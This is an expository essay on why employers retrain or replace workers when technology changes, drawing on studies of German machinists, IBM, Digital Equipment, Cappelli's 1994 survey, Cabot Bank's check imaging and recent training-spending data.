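A firm buys machines before it compares retraining its workers with replacing them. For example, a firm that would have kept its manual lathes for another five years buys CNC machines now because trained operators are available, so its machinists need retraining five years earlier.

Janssen and Mohrenweiser could not measure how much each of these mechanisms contributed, because the social security records cover wages and occupations but not training courses. One result suggests that early exposure to CNC helped. Machinists who graduated in 1984 lost about 5.9% in wages, while those who graduated in 1989 lost about 2.4%. The later graduates were more likely to have had some practice with CNC, because some firms had begun teaching it before the reform and the government had given scholarships to a small number of outstanding graduates to learn it.

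Age explains little here, because these machinists had more than 30 years of work left, ample time for a course to pay for itself. The time left to recover training costs matters less to an employer when someone else has already paid to train another candidate.

### How reliable is the comparison?

The estimate assumes that machinists and mechanics would have kept earning similar wages without the new graduates. The two trades had much in common, including their employers, union and pay agreements. However, CNC machines were changing machining but not assembly when the graduates arrived, so machinists with only manual skills might have fallen behind even without the apprenticeship reform.

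Janssen and Mohrenweiser found that machining as a whole was not in decline, since machinists who graduated with CNC training from 1991 onwards earned about as much as mechanics who graduated at the same time. This does not show whether the older machinists' losses came from competition with graduates or from lacking a skill that the new machines required, because the later machinists would have done well in either case. A test of 21 false starting dates between 1987 and 2009 has the same limitation. The true date, 1991, fitted the wage records best, but CNC was becoming standard in German factories at about that time.

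Two other differences between the trades could bias the estimate in opposite directions. The mechanics' curriculum also changed in 1987, although not because of any fundamentally new technology. If better-trained newcomers held back the older mechanics too, the comparison understates the machinists' loss. Firms that became more productive with CNC may also have needed more mechanics to assemble what they made, which would overstate the loss. To check for this second bias, Janssen and Mohrenweiser repeated the comparison using mechanics who had trained at firms without machinists. The estimated wage loss was 4.0%, slightly more than before.

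Their strictest test let wages in the two trades follow separate trends, which cut the estimated loss from 3.7% to 1.4%. They prefer the higher figure because a missed promotion widens a wage gap year after year, and separate trends would hide part of that effect. This is a reasonable defence, and the evidence is strong that machinists without CNC training fell behind for the rest of the period, but it is less clear whether they lost 1% or 4% of their wages.

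### What valve makers gained from training

Plants that did train their operators seem to have got more out of the machines. *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2007) compared American valve factories that used similar production methods. Janssen and Mohrenweiser cite its finding that, in the late 1990s, plants with formal CNC training cut the time needed to set up and run the machines by about 50% more than plants with comparable machines and no such training.

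The gap may partly reflect good management, since a well-run plant is likely both to train its operators and to use its machines well. Still, training could plausibly matter so much because plants that bought the new equipment also began making more customised valves. Small batches require more frequent setups than long runs of identical valves, and each new design gives the operator another program to get right.

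*International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009), a companion study that also covers Britain, found almost identical efficiency gains in Britain and the United States. In both countries, plants that adopted the technology needed operators with more technical and problem-solving skills, and introduced new personnel practices to support those skills. The formal courses in some American plants show that training was one way to get those skills. Plant-level comparisons cannot show how many existing operators learned the new work and how many left.

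Firms could also take programming out of the machinist's job. Janssen and Mohrenweiser cite a 1996 comparison in which 66% of German firms wrote their CNC programs in-house, compared with about 8% of French and British firms. Firms in countries without an apprenticeship system like Germany's largely paid outside specialists to write them. Their machinists could keep their jobs with less retraining, but they did not learn programming, the most valuable part of the new skill.

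American machinists had no national curriculum to update, and their union tried to provide some of the missing training. According to *Successful worker training programs* (1987), the International Association of Machinists gave computer instruction to every member who attended its education programmes. The union was also developing courses to help its officials deal with new technology, and had drawn up a "Worker's Technology Bill of Rights".

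### Redeployment at IBM

While German law discouraged dismissals, a few large American companies had promised to avoid them. The best known was the computer maker IBM, which went without layoffs for seven decades, according to Marketplace's *IBM* (2016). *Rebalancing the workforce at IBM* (Greenhalgh, McKersie and Gilkey, 1985) presented the company as a case study of "redeployment and revitalization". Redeployment meant moving people from disappearing jobs to ones IBM needed to fill.

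IBM supported this with a large training operation, which Galagan described in *IBM Gets Its Arms Around Education* (January 1989). Its 390,000 employees each spent about 12 days a year in training, 5 million days in all. The $900 million annual budget covered teachers, equipment and buildings but not the trainees' salaries. In one of IBM's own planning examples, an employee cost $50,000 a year in pay and benefits, or roughly $200 per working day. At that rate, the trainees' time cost another $1 billion. These figures cover every kind of course, including management training and classes for new recruits, so only part of the money paid for retraining.

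Ursula Fairbairn, who ran education at IBM, told Galagan that the company trained people for other jobs when new technology or a reorganisation made their old ones unnecessary. By then IBM had drawn up training plans for 85 major jobs. Employees moving into programming took different courses from new recruits with computer science degrees. When the typewriter plant at Lexington, Kentucky, switched to electronic models and a largely computer-controlled assembly line, IBM retrained hundreds of assemblers in electronics, robotics and computers.

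IBM's daily costs give an estimate of T for one person. A day's teaching cost $350 at a central institute (more than half of it for travel and lodging), $150 in a classroom at the employee's own plant, and $75 by self-study. With $200 a day in pay added, a three-month course of 60 working days would have cost about $33,000 at an institute, $21,000 at the plant, and $16,500 by self-study. These amounts are similar to the $21,000 in the invented example.

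If a firm has promised no layoffs and hires a newcomer, it must still pay $50,000 a year to the employee whose old job has gone. Retraining that employee is cheaper, even with the $33,000 course, as long as the firm has a job for them afterward.

*IBM Wants Its Managers to Encourage Certain Workers to Leave the Company* reported in 1991 that IBM's executives also thought the promise made employees more loyal and more willing to take on new assignments than people at other companies. A worker who trusts the firm has less reason to resist a new machine or a transfer. If the executives were right, the promise raised p, the chance that retraining would succeed, but their opinion is the only evidence for this.

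### Redeployment at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment, the second-largest American computer company, also had a long tradition of avoiding layoffs. *Employment security at DEC* (Kochan, MacDuffie and Osterman, 1988) is a case study of the company from when that tradition was still intact. In the mid-1980s Digital moved about 4,000 people out of manufacturing because of changes in technology, such as the end of wiring by hand. John Sims, a vice president, recalled in the internal newsletter *MGMT MEMO* (Seltzer, 1990) that managers had worked with people individually and slowly, finding them new jobs at Digital or helping them to leave. He said that rapid growth had often made such moves possible.

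By 1990 Digital was growing slowly, and it had set up a formal "transition" programme for American employees whose jobs it no longer needed. The first aim was to retrain them for other work at Digital, and many people moved from staff positions into jobs dealing with customers. The company raised its American training budget by about 60%, according to another of Seltzer's newsletters, and offered extra courses for sales staff. It also set aside $150 million for the programme in one quarter, which cut that quarter's earnings from $1.40 a share to $0.20.

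The newsletter was management's account, and some employees saw the programme differently. In the press report *Down Time*, workers in manufacturing and other shrinking departments said they expected Digital to force them out if they refused retraining or a transfer, usually into sales. Selling requires quite different abilities from soldering circuit boards, so these moves were probably less likely to succeed than teaching a machinist to program.

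Ken Olsen, Digital's president, explained in the June 1990 newsletter why the company kept having too many factory workers. Manufacturing became 15% more efficient every year, so output had to grow 15% a year to keep everyone busy. If output stayed flat, about 13 of every 100 factory workers would have nothing to do after one year, and about 34 after three. Retraining could help them only if other departments added jobs at least as fast.

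### Why both companies gave up the promise

Neither IBM nor Digital grew fast enough. Both had made their money from large, expensive systems, and by 1990 customers were turning to smaller ones. Olsen complained that rivals were selling machines cheaply without the services Digital included in its price.

IBM's difficulties had begun earlier. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that most analysts agreed the company had hired too many people in the early 1980s because it expected more business than it got. IBM offered early retirement that year, and its chief executive told employees that the plan would help preserve full employment. In 1988 the company announced that it would phase out some manufacturing in four US states and Ontario, and expected 3,000 to 4,000 people to retire or leave, with no layoffs. According to Tech Monitor, 21,500 people left in the first two rounds of early retirement.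 The third round offered one week's pay for every six months of service. It covered four plants, including Lexington, where IBM had retrained the typewriter assemblers.

IBM expected to have 307,000 employees at the end of 1992, down from 406,000 in 1986. That December it announced 25,000 further job cuts and a $6 billion restructuring charge, and conceded that it would probably have to abandon its no-layoff policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Will Slash 25,000 Jobs in Restructuring*. The first forced layoffs came in early 1993, at its headquarters in Armonk, New York.

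Digital gave up sooner, announcing in January 1991 that it would lay off 3,500 people after 3,700 others had left voluntarily. The Los Angeles Times' *3,500 to Lose Jobs in Digital's First Layoffs* reported that profit had fallen by 83% in the quarter that ended the previous September. Five months after the announcement, the company was preparing up to 7,200 more job cuts, Edelman (1991) wrote in *7,200 at Digital face new layoffs*. Its workforce eventually fell from 137,000 in 1989 to 85,000. By then, according to Black's *Digital plans up to 20,000 job cuts*, a new chief executive was telling staff that Digital's revenue suggested a company of 65,000 people or fewer.

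This does not show that retraining failed at either company, because a company that needs a quarter fewer people has far fewer jobs to move anyone into, however well it trains. Wall Street analysts thought Digital's programme was too slow and too caring, but it is impossible to tell from two companies that both shrank whether earlier layoffs would have saved more jobs. Their records show only that redeployment handled thousands of people at a time while sales were rising, as it had in the growing offices that Weinberg studied in the 1950s, and that voluntary departures covered the gap for several years after growth slowed.

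The job guarantee had also affected where people lived and what skills they learned. IBM had long been the main employer in Dutchess County, New York, and when it shed thousands of workers there, few other local firms could hire them. The American Prospect's *System Crash* (1994) compared them with the steelworkers of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had lost their jobs a decade earlier. Courses that had prepared workers for their next position at IBM were less useful once IBM no longer had one for them.

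## Laying off and hiring at the same time in the 1990s

IBM and Digital ended their job guarantees when they came to need far fewer people. In the same decade, many other American employers cut jobs because they were reorganising their work, and some hired at the same time. Cappelli reports two surveys of employers by the American Management Association, a business training organisation. In 1997, 66% of respondents attributed their downsizing during the 1990s to internal restructuring and "reengineering", the redesign of how work is done. Economists had more often explained job cuts by economic downturns. In 2000, roughly a third of companies said they were hiring during layoffs to get the skills their restructuring plans required.

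The one-third figure shows that churning was common, but not how many workers it affected. A company that dismissed 500 people and hired five programmers counts the same as one that replaced a whole department. It is also unclear how many of the laid-off workers could have learned the new skills.

Companies seem to have retrained more when the skill they wanted was scarce, which raised R, the cost of replacement. A 1990 report described corporate computer departments as especially inclined to hire rather than retrain. In the mid-1990s, however, many firms moved to client-server computing, in which desktop computers draw on data held on shared central machines. Experienced staff were hard to find, and Cappelli cites a 1995 survey in which 96% of firms did at least some retraining for the change.

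### Which employers offered retraining

To find out why some employers retrain workers at risk while others churn, Cappelli used a telephone survey that the US Census Bureau carried out in August and September 1994. It covered private workplaces with more than 20 employees, which made up only about 15% of American workplaces but employed about 75% of workers. Interviewers spoke to plant and local site managers instead of head offices because Cappelli wanted to know about actual practice, not company policy. Of the 4,633 eligible workplaces, 72% took part.

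Interviewers asked whether the workplace currently provided "retraining opportunities to employees at risk of losing their jobs due to economic conditions". The last phrase excluded workers at risk because of poor performance. The answer was yes at 35.6% of the 1,458 workplaces with complete answers.

Some managers may have said they didn't offer retraining because none of their workers were at risk of losing their jobs. Cappelli therefore repeated the analysis on 322 workplaces where jobs were more likely to be in danger, because skill requirements had risen in the previous three years and the workplace was operating below capacity. In this group, 38.4% of managers said they offered retraining.

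He tested four explanations for the difference between employers:

- Employers retrain to preserve working relationships. He measured this by three practices that depend on such relationships. Self-managed teams organise their own work. In total quality management programmes, groups of employees look for the causes of defects and fix them. Flexible hours let people choose when they start and finish, so colleagues have to cover for one another and hand over tasks.
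- Employers retrain because dismissing and hiring people is expensive. He measured this by whether the workplace had a severance plan and how much it spent on recruiting.
- Employers retrain because they invest heavily in training of every kind. He measured this by spending on formal training.
- Employers retrain because they treat employees well in general. He measured this by health insurance, family leave, profit sharing and stock options.

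Cappelli's model also allowed for other differences between workplaces, including industry, size, union coverage and the schooling of the workforce. Its results are in odds, which are the chance that a workplace offers retraining divided by the chance that it does not. The table, calculated from his published coefficients, shows how much each characteristic multiplied these odds.

| Characteristic of the workplace | All 1,458 workplaces | 322 with rising skill needs and idle capacity |
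|---|---|---|
| Has a total quality management programme | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Offers flexible hours | 2.2 | 2.8 (borderline) |
| Has 10 percentage points more of its staff in self-managed teams | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Has a severance plan | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Spends one percentage point more of labour costs on recruiting | no clear relationship | no clear relationship |
| Spends one percentage point more of labour costs on formal training | no clear relationship | 0.9 |
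| Offers stock options | no clear relationship | 3.8 |

For example, a workplace with a 30% chance of offering retraining has odds of 0.43. If a quality programme multiplies those odds by 2.7, the chance rises to about 54%.

The three practices that depend on working relationships predicted retraining in both groups. The odds of retraining were also about 1.8 times as high in workplaces where jobs had come to require more skill as in other workplaces. Cappelli's estimates for the full sample imply that the chance of retraining rose with size up to about 195 employees and then fell, so size mattered less than IBM's example might suggest.

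Among general benefits, only stock options predicted retraining, and only in the smaller group. Cappelli's explanation is that options promise people a later reward for effort they make now, and a layoff would break that promise. But he tested five kinds of benefit in two samples, so one positive result could also be due to chance.

In the smaller group, workplaces that spent more on training were less likely to offer retraining. A workplace that spent 10% of its labour costs on formal courses had roughly 40% lower odds of offering retraining than one that spent 5%. This is surprising because training spending includes any money spent on retraining. Cappelli suggests that employers who replace workers must spend more to teach the newcomers. If he is right, a large training budget can be a sign of churning.

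### Did the cost of replacement matter?

The break-even condition implies that expensive hiring should lead to more retraining. The lack of any link with recruiting costs may not count against it, because the survey measured each workplace's total spending on recruiting, not its spending per hire. If one workplace hires ten people at $5,000 each and another of the same size hires five at $10,000 each, both spend $50,000, although R is higher at the second. An employer that churns a lot will also have a large recruiting bill for that reason alone.

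Recruiting is only a small part of the cost of hiring, which for Swiss employers was mostly lost output and colleagues' time. Cappelli measured neither, so his result is weak evidence against the idea that employers compare the cost of training workers with the cost of replacing them.

The result for severance plans is harder to explain. In the full sample, they were associated with more retraining, as the break-even condition predicts, but in the smaller group they were associated with much less. Cappelli suggests that employers already cutting jobs use severance pay instead of retraining.

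That is plausible, because every workplace in the smaller group had idle capacity. An employer with too little work may have no open jobs to retrain workers for, and a severance plan gives it an established way to lay them off.

### Social capital and the break-even condition

Cappelli concluded that employers retrain workers at least partly to preserve social capital, by which he means the value of the relationships among people who work together. These relationships can still be useful when a worker's skills are out of date. A new hire may know the new software perfectly but not know whom to ask about an unusual order or whose estimates to trust.

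How much it matters that workers know each other depends on how the employer organises work. On a traditional assembly line, workers follow set rules and procedures, so managers can replace one person without disturbing the others much. A team that divides up its own work relies more on its members knowing each other. Cappelli's explanation therefore accounts for why some employers retrain workers and others do not, which cannot be explained by a general argument that layoffs are bad for morale.

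Let S be the value of the working relationships that an employer loses when it replaces someone. Replacement then costs R + S. A failed attempt at retraining also ends in replacement, so the employer loses S in that case too, and the break-even condition becomes:

T < p(R + S)

Suppose the worker in the earlier invented example, whose training cost $21,000, belongs to a close team and S is $7,000. Replacing the worker then costs $42,000 instead of $35,000, and the chance of success at which retraining breaks even drops from 0.6 to 0.5. An employer that put the chance of success at 0.55 would retrain this worker but replace an assembly-line worker with the same skills and pay, for whom S is close to zero.

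Retraining can also damage relationships if it moves the worker to another department. If only half of S survives the move, the condition becomes T < p(R + S/2), and the break-even chance is about 0.55. Cappelli thinks retrained workers usually keep most of their contacts, because the workplaces in the survey had only 119 employees on average. The Digital factory workers who moved into sales would probably have kept fewer of theirs.

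The $7,000 is an assumption, because nobody measured S in dollars. The survey shows that employers with certain practices were more likely to offer retraining, but not whether they had calculated the value of their employees' relationships.

### How much the 1994 survey can prove

Managers skilled enough to run teams and quality programmes may also be better at planning ahead, and so at retraining people before a crisis. Cappelli controlled for many workplace features but had no direct measure of managers' ability. Flexible hours help his case because they depend on cooperation between colleagues without being a form of teamwork, but they are also an ordinary employee benefit.

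The survey took place only once, so it cannot show which practice came first. An employer might introduce teams and then retrain people to keep the teams together, or promise job security first and find that stable staff made teams easier to introduce. Cappelli acknowledged this and ran a statistical test for signs that causation ran in both directions. He used other workplace features, such as job rotation, job sharing and the number of management levels, to predict which workplaces would have teams, quality programmes and flexible hours. Two-way causation would have been likely if these predictions had added anything to his model, but he concluded that they did not.

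This test works only if features such as job rotation have no separate link to retraining, but they may well have one, since workers who rotate already know several jobs and are easier to move. The published result also contains an error. The test statistic of 1.2 indicates no relationship, but the p-value of 0.00 would indicate a strong one. The p-value is probably a misprint, since the statistic fits Cappelli's conclusion. He warned that such tests are not definitive.

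The answers are ambiguous. Cappelli took the small difference between 35.6% and 38.4% as a sign that few managers had said no because they had no workers at risk of layoff. However, idle capacity and rising skill requirements only make layoffs more likely, so some of the 322 workplaces may also have had nobody at risk. Managers who said yes might have offered a course to three people or to 300. The question also did not cover outside hiring, so the 64% who said no were not necessarily laying off and hiring at the same time.

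### A food plant that changed its machinery

In a case study, the sociologist Roberto Fernandez followed the hourly production workers at a food-processing plant before and after the company retooled it. He studied the new machinery, how each job's requirements changed, and the effect on pay.

Fernandez wanted to avoid a problem in earlier research on technology and wages. Workers who use advanced equipment often earn more, but that may be because more capable workers choose, or get, the jobs that involve it. The food plant's existing workers had not chosen their jobs with the new machinery in mind, so comparing their pay before and after the company installed it gives a better measure of how the technology affected wages.

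Pay became more unequal after the retooling, and the gap between racial groups widened. A pay gap can widen without anyone taking a pay cut. If one worker's hourly wage rises from $12 to $12.50 and another's from $14 to $17, the gap between them grows from $2 to $4.50.

Fernandez found that the company's choices about organisation and personnel strongly reduced the machinery's effect on pay, and concluded that the pay gap would have widened even more without them. He called these "high road" choices, meaning that management invests in workers and their jobs instead of competing by keeping labour cheap. The study is good evidence that keeping existing workers does not spread the gains evenly, but it covers only one plant, and other companies might have chosen differently.

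Fernandez also studied a food-processing plant, probably the same one, as it moved from central Milwaukee to the suburbs. The description of his research grant on Grantome, a database of grants, covers both changing skill requirements and the movement of jobs away from the central-city areas where many minority workers lived. In *Race, Spatial Mismatch, and Job Accessibility* (2006), he treated the move as an outside shock, because the workers had not chosen the new site. The move also matters for retraining, because a worker who cannot get to the new site cannot use a new skill there. For that worker, p, the chance that retraining succeeds, is close to zero, however good the course.

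### Check imaging in two departments of one bank

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied two departments that adopted the same technology in the same year at a large American bank they called Cabot Bank. Over 15 months from April 1998 they interviewed managers, supervisors and clerks, watched the work in each department for about ten hours, and collected the bank's records on pay and productivity.

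The bank's customers deposited about 2.8 million paper checks a day. In 1994 the bank introduced cameras that photographed each check and software that read the amounts. Any authorised employee could then see the check on a screen. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of the checks.

The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before the change, a proof machine operator removed the staples from a bundle of checks, typed in the amounts, checked the total against the deposit slip, and looked for the mistake if the two didn't match. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank kept these tasks in one job because passing paper from desk to desk was slow and costly. Once clerks could send pictures of the checks instead, managers followed the equipment seller's advice and divided the work. The computer took over entering the amounts it could read, and employees did the rest in three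 specialised jobs.

| Job | Workers per million checks | Average hourly pay (1998 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator, 1988 | 67 | $10.03 |
| Check preparer, 1998: removes staples and turns checks the right way | 16 | $9.51 |
| Keyer, 1998: types amounts the computer cannot read | 15 | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy |
| Image balancer, 1998: traces errors on a screen | 22 | $11.00 |

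Managers recruited former proof machine operators as image balancers because the operators had already shown they could trace errors. The bank gave them 36 hours of classes, which began with computer games to teach them to use a mouse, and then two weeks of support from an experienced balancer. Most of the operators made the move successfully.

T was therefore small. Even if a trainee produced nothing during the classes and the two weeks of practice, and the experienced colleague spent those two weeks only on helping, the wages would come to only about $2,000, a tenth of an operator's annual pay. If eight in ten trainees succeeded, retraining would have been worthwhile as long as replacing an operator cost more than about $2,600. Running the classes would add something to T, though probably not enough to change the decision.

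The bank did not need to lay anyone off, because it was buying other banks. The department grew from 67 workers in 1988 to 148 in 1998, while the number of checks nearly tripled. At the 1988 number of checks per worker, it would have needed about 188 workers. The bank therefore hired about 40 fewer people than it otherwise would have, just as Weinberg's offices had hired fewer people when they installed their first computers.

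Not all of the new skills had a secure future. The best keyers earned $13.50 an hour, the highest pay in the department, but better software was already reducing the need for them. Other banks could also move keying elsewhere, because the work no longer required the paper. SunTrust, for instance, sent images from many of its sites to one office near Atlanta.

### Broader jobs upstairs

The upstairs department handled the roughly 3% of checks that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stop-payment requests, and large checks whose signatures the bank had to verify. Each clerk dealt with one kind of problem. If a customer wrote a large check with too little money in the account and then asked the bank to stop it, three clerks might each search a box for the same check. The customer could also pay two fees when only one was due.

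The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what annoyed them and what would help, and the clerks agreed that one person should handle every problem on a customer's account. The bank adopted the plan and gave each clerk 80 hours of training, half of it in a classroom. At the clerks' average wage, the 80 hours cost about $850 per clerk.

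The bank reorganised the work before it introduced check imaging. The reorganisation cut the number of clerks needed for 65,000 problem checks a day from 650 to 530, and imaging cut it to 470, so two-thirds of the reduction came from the reorganisation. But managers had designed the new system with imaging in mind, and Autor and colleagues think the managers might not have found the reorganisation worthwhile without it.

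All 180 job cuts came through attrition, because about 30% of the clerks left every year. At that rate, about 195 of the 650 would have left in the first year, and the bank would have had to hire 75 people to end the year with 530. Another 159 would have left in the second year, and the bank would have had to hire about 100 to end with 470. In total, the bank would have hired about 175 people while shrinking the department by more than a quarter.

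The bank used its vacancies to change the kind of worker it hired. Managers found that clerks could learn the computer skills, but it was harder to teach them to "see the whole picture" of how one problem with a check led to another. They began asking applicants about problems they had solved in earlier jobs or at school, which favoured people who had been to college. The department had not recruited college graduates before. Cabot retrained its existing workers and, as others left, hired for the skills it found hard to teach. Almost all of the 180 lost positions had belonged to people whose formal education ended with high school.

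Pay rose upstairs because the clerks' broader skills were now useful to competing banks, as Becker's theory predicts. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, went from $10.64 before the reorganisation to $13.50 in 1998. This 27% increase probably overstates what a typical clerk gained. According to Autor and colleagues, the earlier figure covers only the lower-level staff, who made up 80% of the department, while the later one covers the whole unit, including some new hires with more education. Their summary of the study in the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) instead gives both figures for lower-level workers and dates the first to 1988. The incumbents' gains from promotion are clearer, since most moved up a pay grade after training.

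Cappelli's theory does not explain very well why the bank retrained the upstairs clerks. Their old jobs were narrow, and 30% of them left each year, so there were probably few long-standing relationships to protect. The low cost of the training is a simpler explanation. The clerks also knew how the bank handled problem checks, which a new hire would have had to learn.

The two departments divided their work differently partly because their tasks differed. Removing staples has little to do with tracing an error in a deposit, so the bank lost little by having workers specialise downstairs once images could move freely. Upstairs, someone who knew about a stopped payment could also prevent a mistaken overdraft fee. The technology removed some of the work in both departments, but managers decided whether the remaining jobs would require more skill. Some other banks introduced check imaging and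 kept their clerks in narrow jobs.

Autor and colleagues got their pay and productivity figures from the bank's managers and had no independent source to check them against, though the wages matched what long-serving workers remembered. They interviewed people who still worked at the bank, so the study cannot show what happened to clerks who left, or whether some resigned because they disliked the new jobs.

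### Did technology change the workforce, or did skilled workplaces adopt it first?

At Cabot, the researchers could see what the bank did before and after it installed the cameras. Comparisons across many workplaces are often less clear. If factories with advanced machines have a more educated workforce, their managers may have retrained or replaced people when the machines arrived, or the workforce may have been more educated from the beginning.

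In a 1997 study, the economists Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske examined American factories' use of automation such as programmable controllers, computer-aided design and numerically controlled machine tools. Factories that used more of these technologies paid higher wages and employed more educated workers and more managers, professionals and skilled craft workers. But when the economists followed factories over time, they found little link between adopting the technologies and an increase in the skills of the workforce. The factories that adopted them already had more skilled workers.

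More recent evidence from the Netherlands shows a similar pattern. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) uses records that link workers to employers from 2009 to 2020. Firms that adopted robots had already hired workers with greater earning potential before adopting them, especially in occupations that robots did not directly affect. These differences between workers accounted for about half of the initially estimated effects of robots. A study that compared adopters with other firms and ignored these differences would therefore overstate the effects of robots, good or bad.

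Employers may adopt a technology first where their workers are most likely to learn it. Workers with more schooling or experience of similar equipment have a higher p, so for the same T and R their employer has more reason to retrain them. In Cappelli's smaller group, each extra year of average schooling raised the odds of retraining by about 70%, which fits this pattern. If early adopters have the workers who are easiest to retrain, later adopters may not match their success.

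Managers can also raise workers' skills before installing new machines. Cabot reorganised the upstairs department and trained its clerks while they still worked with paper. A study that started its comparison when the cameras began working would have missed most of the change.

A stable skill level also does not prove that an employer kept its workers. Suppose a factory with 100 machinists, half of whom have been to college, dismisses 30 and hires 30 others with the same schooling who know how to program the new machines. The share with a college education stays at 50%. Doms, Dunne and Troske measured the composition of the workforce, so this factory would look the same in their data as one that retrained all 100 machinists.

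## Training budgets and the dispute over a skills gap, 2000 to 2020

Firms that hire for new skills, as many American employers did in the 1990s, have less need to teach them. Surveys show that employers in the United States and Britain cut training after 2000. Over the same years, American employers complained more and more that they could not find people with the right skills. Economists disagreed about whether workers lacked those skills or employers had stopped teaching them.

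### Did employers cut training?

The best American evidence comes from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a nationally representative household survey. Waddoups (2016), in *Did Employers in the United States Back Away from Skills Training*, found that the share of workers receiving employer-paid training fell by 28% between 2001 and 2009. A fall of that size would, for example, take the share from 25 workers in 100 to 18. The decline affected almost every industry, and workers of all ages, levels of education and lengths of service.

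Both were recession years, but the second recession was much deeper, so part of the fall may have been temporary cost-cutting, though probably not all of it. Large firms had long trained more than small ones, and *Has the Large Firm Training Advantage Declined During the 2000s?* (2018) attributes about a third of the fall among men, and a quarter among women, to that lead shrinking. Cappelli (2014) reports in *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages and Skill Mismatches* that the number of American apprentices in programmes registered with the Department of Labor also fell, from roughly 500,000 in 2003 to 280,000 in 2012.

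In Britain the main source is the Department for Education's *Employer Skills Survey*. Its 2024 edition interviewed 22,712 employers by telephone and asked 5,935 of them in a follow-up what they spent on training. They spent an average of £1,700 per employee, down from £1,960 in 2022 at the same prices. The Learning and Work Institute's *Falling short* (2025) puts the 2005 figure at £2,634, which means a real fall of 36% by 2024. Spending per employee has fallen by 23% since 2017, when the government introduced an apprenticeship levy meant to raise it.

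Continental Europe shows no such fall, at least on a cruder measure. According to Eurostat's *Statistics on continuing vocational training in enterprises* (2023), 67.4% of EU enterprises with ten or more staff provided some training in 2020, even though it was the first year of the pandemic. The share was nearly the same, about two-thirds, in an earlier round of the survey, which Cappelli cites.

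| Survey | What it counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, household survey | Share of workers given employer-paid training | 2001 | 28% lower in 2009 |
| Britain, employer survey | Real spending per employee | £2,634 in 2005 | £1,700 in 2024 |
| Britain, employer survey | Share of workplaces that trained anyone | 66% in 2017 | 59% in 2024 |
| European Union, employer survey | Share of enterprises that trained anyone | about two-thirds | 67.4% in 2020 |

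The rows measure different things. The European figures count an enterprise as a trainer even if it sends only one person in 500 on a course, so training could shrink considerably without changing them. In Britain, the share of workplaces that trained anyone fell by about a tenth between 2017 and 2024, while spending per employee fell by almost a quarter, so the workplaces that still trained must also have been spending less.

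Small changes in a survey question can also produce very different answers. A 2011 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, which Cappelli cites, found that only 21% of American employees had gained new skills through formal employer training in the previous five years. The Russell Sage Foundation (2020) published a survey in which about half of working American adults had received training from their employer in the previous 12 months. The difference is more likely to come from the questions than from a large increase in training. The second survey probably counted a safety briefing or an hour on a new payroll system, while the first asked whether people had learned something new. In American surveys from around 1995, workplace safety was the most common training topic, and the totals included a salesman showing office staff how to use a new copier.

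Figures on training spending from trade bodies and consulting firms are even less reliable. Companies choose whether to answer these surveys, those with large training departments have the most reason to, and a different set may answer the next year. Average spending can therefore rise just because the mix of companies has changed.

None of these surveys separates retraining from other training. The Learning and Work Institute finds that British employers spend disproportionately on highly skilled people, who are seldom those most at risk when a routine job changes. Cappelli's analysis of the 1994 workplace survey also suggested that a big training budget can go to new hires. Falling budgets therefore make it likely, but not certain, that firms did less retraining. A firm could have cut its management seminars and retrained as many machinists as before.

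### Gaps, shortages and mismatches

If employers were training less because they preferred to hire, they would have had trouble once the people they wanted became hard to find. Their complaints about this took several forms. Cappelli explains that in American policy debate, a skills gap means a shortfall in basic abilities such as reading and arithmetic across a whole generation, which people usually blame on schools. A skills shortage means too few people trained for a particular occupation, such as engineering. Skill mismatch is the general term, and it also covers workers who have more skill or education than their jobs use.

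Each version has a different implication for retraining. A true skills gap lowers p, the chance that retraining succeeds, because workers who cannot read a manual are less likely to complete a technical course. A shortage in one occupation raises R, so employers should retrain more, as many did during the move to client-server computing. Workers with more education than their jobs require should be relatively easy to teach.

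American employers complained of shortages in the 2000s while many of them trained less. Cappelli reviewed the employer reports and the academic research and found very little evidence of a skills gap or a shortage, but a good deal of evidence that many workers were overeducated for their jobs.

His main argument concerns pay. An employer who cannot find enough machinists at $20 an hour can offer $23, and if many employers do so, machinists' wages rise. The available studies found no such upward pressure in the years after the 2008 recession. In a survey by the staffing firm Manpower, nearly 20% of American employers with hiring difficulties said applicants would not accept the pay on offer, and only 5% planned to raise it.

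Employers' complaints about hiring also tracked the labour market poorly. Manpower reported that 14% of American employers had difficulty filling jobs in 2010, 52% in 2011 and 39% in 2013, although the economy had hardly changed between 2010 and 2011. The hard-to-fill jobs included those of labourers, drivers and secretaries. The consulting firm Deloitte reported 600,000 manufacturing jobs unfilled for lack of qualified people when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 220,000 manufacturing vacancies of any kind. Among 41 countries, the United States ranked fourth for employer complaints and Britain fourth from the bottom, although their unemployment rates were almost the same.

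Cappelli thought lobbying explained some of the complaints about a skills gap. Technology employers, for instance, wanted more visas for foreign staff. Issues in Science and Technology's *What We Mean When We Talk about Workforce Skills* goes further and treats the complaints as part of a struggle over employers' bargaining power. That may well be right about the reports, but a self-interested complaint can still be true, and some of what employers described was a real change in how they hired.

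Large firms had once recruited young people into a few entry-level jobs and filled the rest by promotion. As workers stayed for shorter periods and firms stopped promoting from within, employers had to recruit for almost every position, and they wanted experience for most of them. In a survey of large companies that Cappelli cites, only 5.5% of new hires came straight from college. In another, each job drew an average of 74 applicants, and the person hired had nine years' experience, which schools cannot supply.

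Cappelli also looked up advertisements for operators of computer-controlled machine tools on one day in May 2014. All required previous experience, mostly with particular brands of machine, and each had at least one requirement that none of the others did. The check was small and informal, but it shows how an employer can face a shortage even when the country has many machinists. If only 30 people within commuting distance meet every requirement, the firm must either pay enough to attract one of them or train someone who meets all but one.

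### Long vacancies in American factories

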